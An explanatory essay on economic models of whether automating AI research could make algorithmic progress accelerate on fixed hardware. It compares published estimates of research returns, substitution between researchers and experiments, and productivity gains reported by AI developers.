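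Including better research raises v. Davidson and Houlden estimate v at about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and settle on 2. Cunningham and colleagues cite older work on the trade-off between training a better model and running one for longer. They write effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is inference compute and γ (gamma) is between 0.15 and 0.3. They estimate that C rises as the 6.5th power of effective compute. Multiplying γ by 6.5 gives a v of about 1 to 2, which is similar to Davidson and Houlden's estimate although the method is quite different. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that their range for γ combines studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

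The choice between v = 1 and v = 2 can decide whether progress accelerates.

| Assumptions | s | r | Result if v = 1 | Result if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inputs, threefold efficiency growth | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Slower labour growth, smaller hardware share | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Tenfold efficiency growth | 0.67 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Progress on small training runs | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

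Results above 1 mean that progress accelerates. No historical data can settle the value of v, because discoveries in other fields, such as battery chemistry, don't make the researchers more capable.

### When algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The hardware correction holds the number of experiments fixed, but better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson give the example of an algorithm that can train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments that once took a large cluster. This seems to remove the hardware correction, so r above 1 would again be enough.

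With a Cobb–Douglas function, however, the condition stays exactly the same, because the historical data have to include cheaper experiments too. The effective quantity of experiments is then A × E, which grew faster than the chips alone:

growth of effort with cheaper experiments = s × (g_A + g_E) + (1−s) × g_L = g_R + s × g_A

Dividing by g_A gives the new return to research, r′:

1/r′ = s + 1/r

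r′ is above 1 when s + 1/r is below 1, which rearranges to the original condition, (1 − s) × r > 1. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, an r of 0.96 becomes an r′ of 0.59. With the slower labour growth and s of 0.4, an r of 1.5 becomes an r′ of 0.94. Both results are below 1, as they were with the hardware correction. An analyst who uses the old r with the new condition counts the compute saved on experiments twice, and would wrongly conclude from an r of 1.5 that progress accelerates.

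Reducing the compute each experiment needs matters much more if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, because the ceiling on research effort then rises in proportion to A. Ideas no longer have to get easier to find for progress to accelerate, as long as r′ is greater than 1. This condition is far less demanding, but neither of the two estimates of r′ above meets it.

When σ is below 1, better researchers can't make up for this shortfall, because the slower-growing input limits how fast research effort can grow in the long run. Suppose v is 2, so each doubling of efficiency quadruples the effective workforce but only doubles the number of experiments. Research effort then only doubles in the long run. If r is 1.5 and s is 0.4, the Cobb–Douglas condition gives 1.8, which predicts acceleration. But when σ is below 1, acceleration requires r′ to be above 1, and here it is only 0.94.

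The same problem arises if the compute needed to run AI systems falls faster than the compute needed for experiments because of new methods such as distillation. If σ is below 1, research on both kinds of efficiency needs a return above 1 for progress to accelerate. The only exception is the unlikely case where ideas for running AI systems more efficiently get easier to find. If σ is above 1, a return above 1 on either kind is enough.

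Cheaper experiments also affect the estimate of σ. To account for them, Whitfill and Wu adjust compute prices in one version of their estimate, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. That version gives 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could still be slightly above 1.

If experiments have to keep up with the leading training runs, however, efficiency cancels out of the number a company can run:

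(A × E) / (A × T) = E / T

On fixed hardware this number never grows, so if σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort returns.

A company could avoid this only if smaller experiments were informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which Eth and Davidson take as a sign that small experiments can replace large ones. But OpenAI was predicting how one training recipe would perform at a larger size. Researchers comparing recipes need to predict which will perform best at that size, and this is harder when the gains change with scale.

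These cases fit into one general model of research on constant compute. Let u be the number of times the effective quantity of experiments doubles when efficiency doubles once. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ × [s × u + (1−s) × v] − β)

Progress accelerates if the whole exponent is above zero. If u is 0, the number of experiments stays fixed, and if u is 1, it grows in proportion to efficiency. Evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution, can't settle the debate alone, because σ describes how researchers and experiments combine at one moment, while u and v describe how past discoveries change the supply of each. An analyst can replace the Cobb–Douglas function in the model with one that has a lower σ, but still needs values for u and v.

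### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was roughly 1 to 4 under past conditions. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for constant hardware because researchers would have less compute for experiments than if hardware kept growing, and because they could no longer look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before.

In Davidson and Houlden's version, r is the number of times AI software doubles when total cognitive research doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. Their r therefore includes v and the labour share, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, with no further correction for hardware. They started with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which compares training efficiency with the number of researchers, and made the adjustments one at a time.

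| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More capable models do better research (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| Post-training also improves models | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI automates research | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden then set a range from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, or 0.4 to 3.6, and treated equal proportional steps within it as equally likely. The chance that r is above 1 is therefore ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%, which they round to 60%. This probability follows from the median and the width of the range, so it is only as reliable as the chain of adjustments.

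Reducing r from 4 to 3 to account for experimental compute is a smaller cut than their own model suggests. The model is a Cobb–Douglas function that weights labour and compute equally. If compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, half of past research growth would have come from compute, and r should fall to 2. Applying the remaining adjustments in proportion gives a median r of about 0.8 instead of 1.2. With the same width of range, the chance of acceleration falls to about 40%, and it is lower still if compute grew faster than the number of researchers.

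Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the best models. Companies couldn't run more of these as their compute grew, because the best models grew too. Research on post-training also depends less on large experiments. If the number of important experiments has been constant, growth in compute explains none of the past progress, and with a Cobb–Douglas function no reduction is needed. The estimate of r that counts only OpenAI's staff then stays at 1.3, which is above the threshold.

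But Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ near zero rests on the same view of experiments. If large experiments are the scarce input, the prospects for acceleration depend almost entirely on whether σ is 1 or well below it. Whitfill and Wu's estimate has serious weaknesses, and Davidson and Houlden call their own choice of σ = 1 an important assumption.

The adjustment of r for fixed hardware scale, from 3 to 1.7, is also uncertain. It uses two estimates of progress in image recognition. OpenAI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Epoch AI, using a method that lets models grow, found that it halved every nine months. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 to remove the gains that depend on larger models. However, OpenAI's estimate covers 2012 to 2019 and Epoch AI's covers 2012 to 2022, so some of the difference may come from the different periods.

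For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit of what any algorithm could do. They put this limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers. They estimate part of that distance by comparing AI training with how efficiently people learn, and the rest from guesses about how much better than a human brain an algorithm could be. They call the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

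### A sudden speed-up and a slow acceleration

In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, the initial jump in the pace of research contributes more than the acceleration that follows. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. With a labour weight of 0.5 and λ = 0.6 for parallel work, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. Together, these changes speed up progress 15-fold on unchanged chips.

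Surveys of researchers suggested speed-ups of 10-fold to 28-fold, but Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because they expect less advanced AI systems to find the easiest improvements first. They assume that software, in their broad sense of the term, recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would mean a doubling every 11 days.

At their median values, each later doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, because the model assumes a lot of duplicated work. The acceleration would be hard to notice at first, and it would eventually reverse as software neared its limit. Even so, they give about a 60% chance that AI research would produce three or more years of overall AI progress in one year without any growth in compute, and about a 20% chance that it would produce ten or more.

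Long training runs could also slow the feedback. A company whose algorithms double in efficiency every 11 days gains little from these improvements if each new AI system takes months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each gain to shorten training. If efficiency has risen 30-fold, for instance, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

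Davidson and Houlden tested a simple version of this idea. For example, if software would normally have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, they assumed it would have to double six times, with the extra doubling used to make training faster. This barely changed their results. The calculation assumes that companies can keep shortening training runs, which becomes harder if reinforcement learning depends on long tasks that a model must carry out in sequence.

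### Feedback between different kinds of research

A single measure of efficiency can hide feedback between several kinds of research. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) develops a general theory of this feedback. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, each technology's progress can depend on the level of every other technology. The theory arranges these effects in a matrix of elasticities, and progress accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

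Suppose a company is improving how efficiently it trains AI systems and how efficiently it runs them, and a 1% rise in either kind of efficiency increases the speed of its own further improvement by 0.8%. If the two were separate, the growth rate of each would fall, because steady growth requires a full 1%. Now suppose a 1% rise in each also increases the speed of the other's improvement by 0.3%. A 1% rise in both then increases the speed of each by 1.1% (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 1.1), so both growth rates rise.

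Cunningham and colleagues use this result to add inference efficiency to their model. They think the feedback through inference efficiency is weak today, because METR's agents in the NanoGPT speedrun quickly stopped finding improvements as spending on them rose. If more or cheaper AI researchers soon run out of ideas, lower running costs do little to advance training research.

Acceleration can also be temporary if AI systems help with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If the two need the same amount at first and AI research makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises only 1.8-fold, and further progress on that process could never raise it beyond twofold. Some individual methods also have limited room for improvement. Code that runs at half of a chip's peak speed, for example,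 can at most become twice as fast. A burst of progress in easily tested areas could therefore end even if the measured feedback was above the threshold when it began.

The theory also includes feedback through the economy, in which better AI earns money that companies can spend on chips and data. Holding hardware fixed removes the feedback through chips, so a calculation for fixed chips understates the chance of acceleration when companies can keep buying more.

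### A test using current AI systems

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether today's AI systems already improve research enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1, and assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With r = 1, each extra point therefore has to increase research effort by 1/6.5 = 0.154, or about 15%. (Percentages here and below are changes in natural logarithms, which are slightly smaller than ordinary percentage increases when the change is small.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more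 than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback is below the threshold.

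The conclusion depends on r. With an r of 2.1, the threshold is 0.154 / 2.1, or about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough for acceleration. With the r of 0.37 estimated for small training runs, the threshold rises to about 42%. A fourfold gain over 16 points is enough if r is above 1.8, a value well within the range of published estimates.

However, researchers' productivity is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output usually rises less than productivity on the tasks that AI helps with. If human labour has a weight of one third and the chips for experiments stay the same, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per point is then only about 3%. The table shows the r needed for acceleration for several reported gains, using the same 16 points for each.

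| Reported gain from AI | r needed if it applies to all research effort | r needed if it applies only to labour, with a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 7.3 | 22 |
| 2-fold (high end of the same survey) | 3.6 | 11 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff) | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 8-fold (code merged per engineer at Anthropic) | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The eightfold rise in merged code between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 probably overstates the gain in research, since engineers can merge more code without learning more. With the hardware correction, even an r of 2.1 is not enough for acceleration in any of these cases. The apparent acceleration at r = 2.1 therefore requires AI systems to raise the productivity of experiments as much as that of people.

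The figure of 6.5 points is also uncertain. It comes from a regression across all models, which gives a steeper line than comparisons within one family. In the earlier comparison of slopes, the average line for the Llama families was about a quarter flatter, which would reduce 6.5 to about 5. A flatter line also implies faster algorithmic progress and so a higher r. With the matching values of r, the threshold is about 17% for the steeper line and 12% for the flatter one. Errors in the slope therefore partly cancel, and both thresholds are above 9%.

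The calculation also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as larger training runs do. If better algorithms help only when training runs are large enough, as in the min(A, T) model, their effect on capability shrinks on fixed hardware. In the extreme case their effect is zero, and then no gain in research productivity can make capabilities accelerate.

A more immediate problem is that 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and AI systems probably contributed little to research at the start and much more at the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold for r = 1 before the hardware correction. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.
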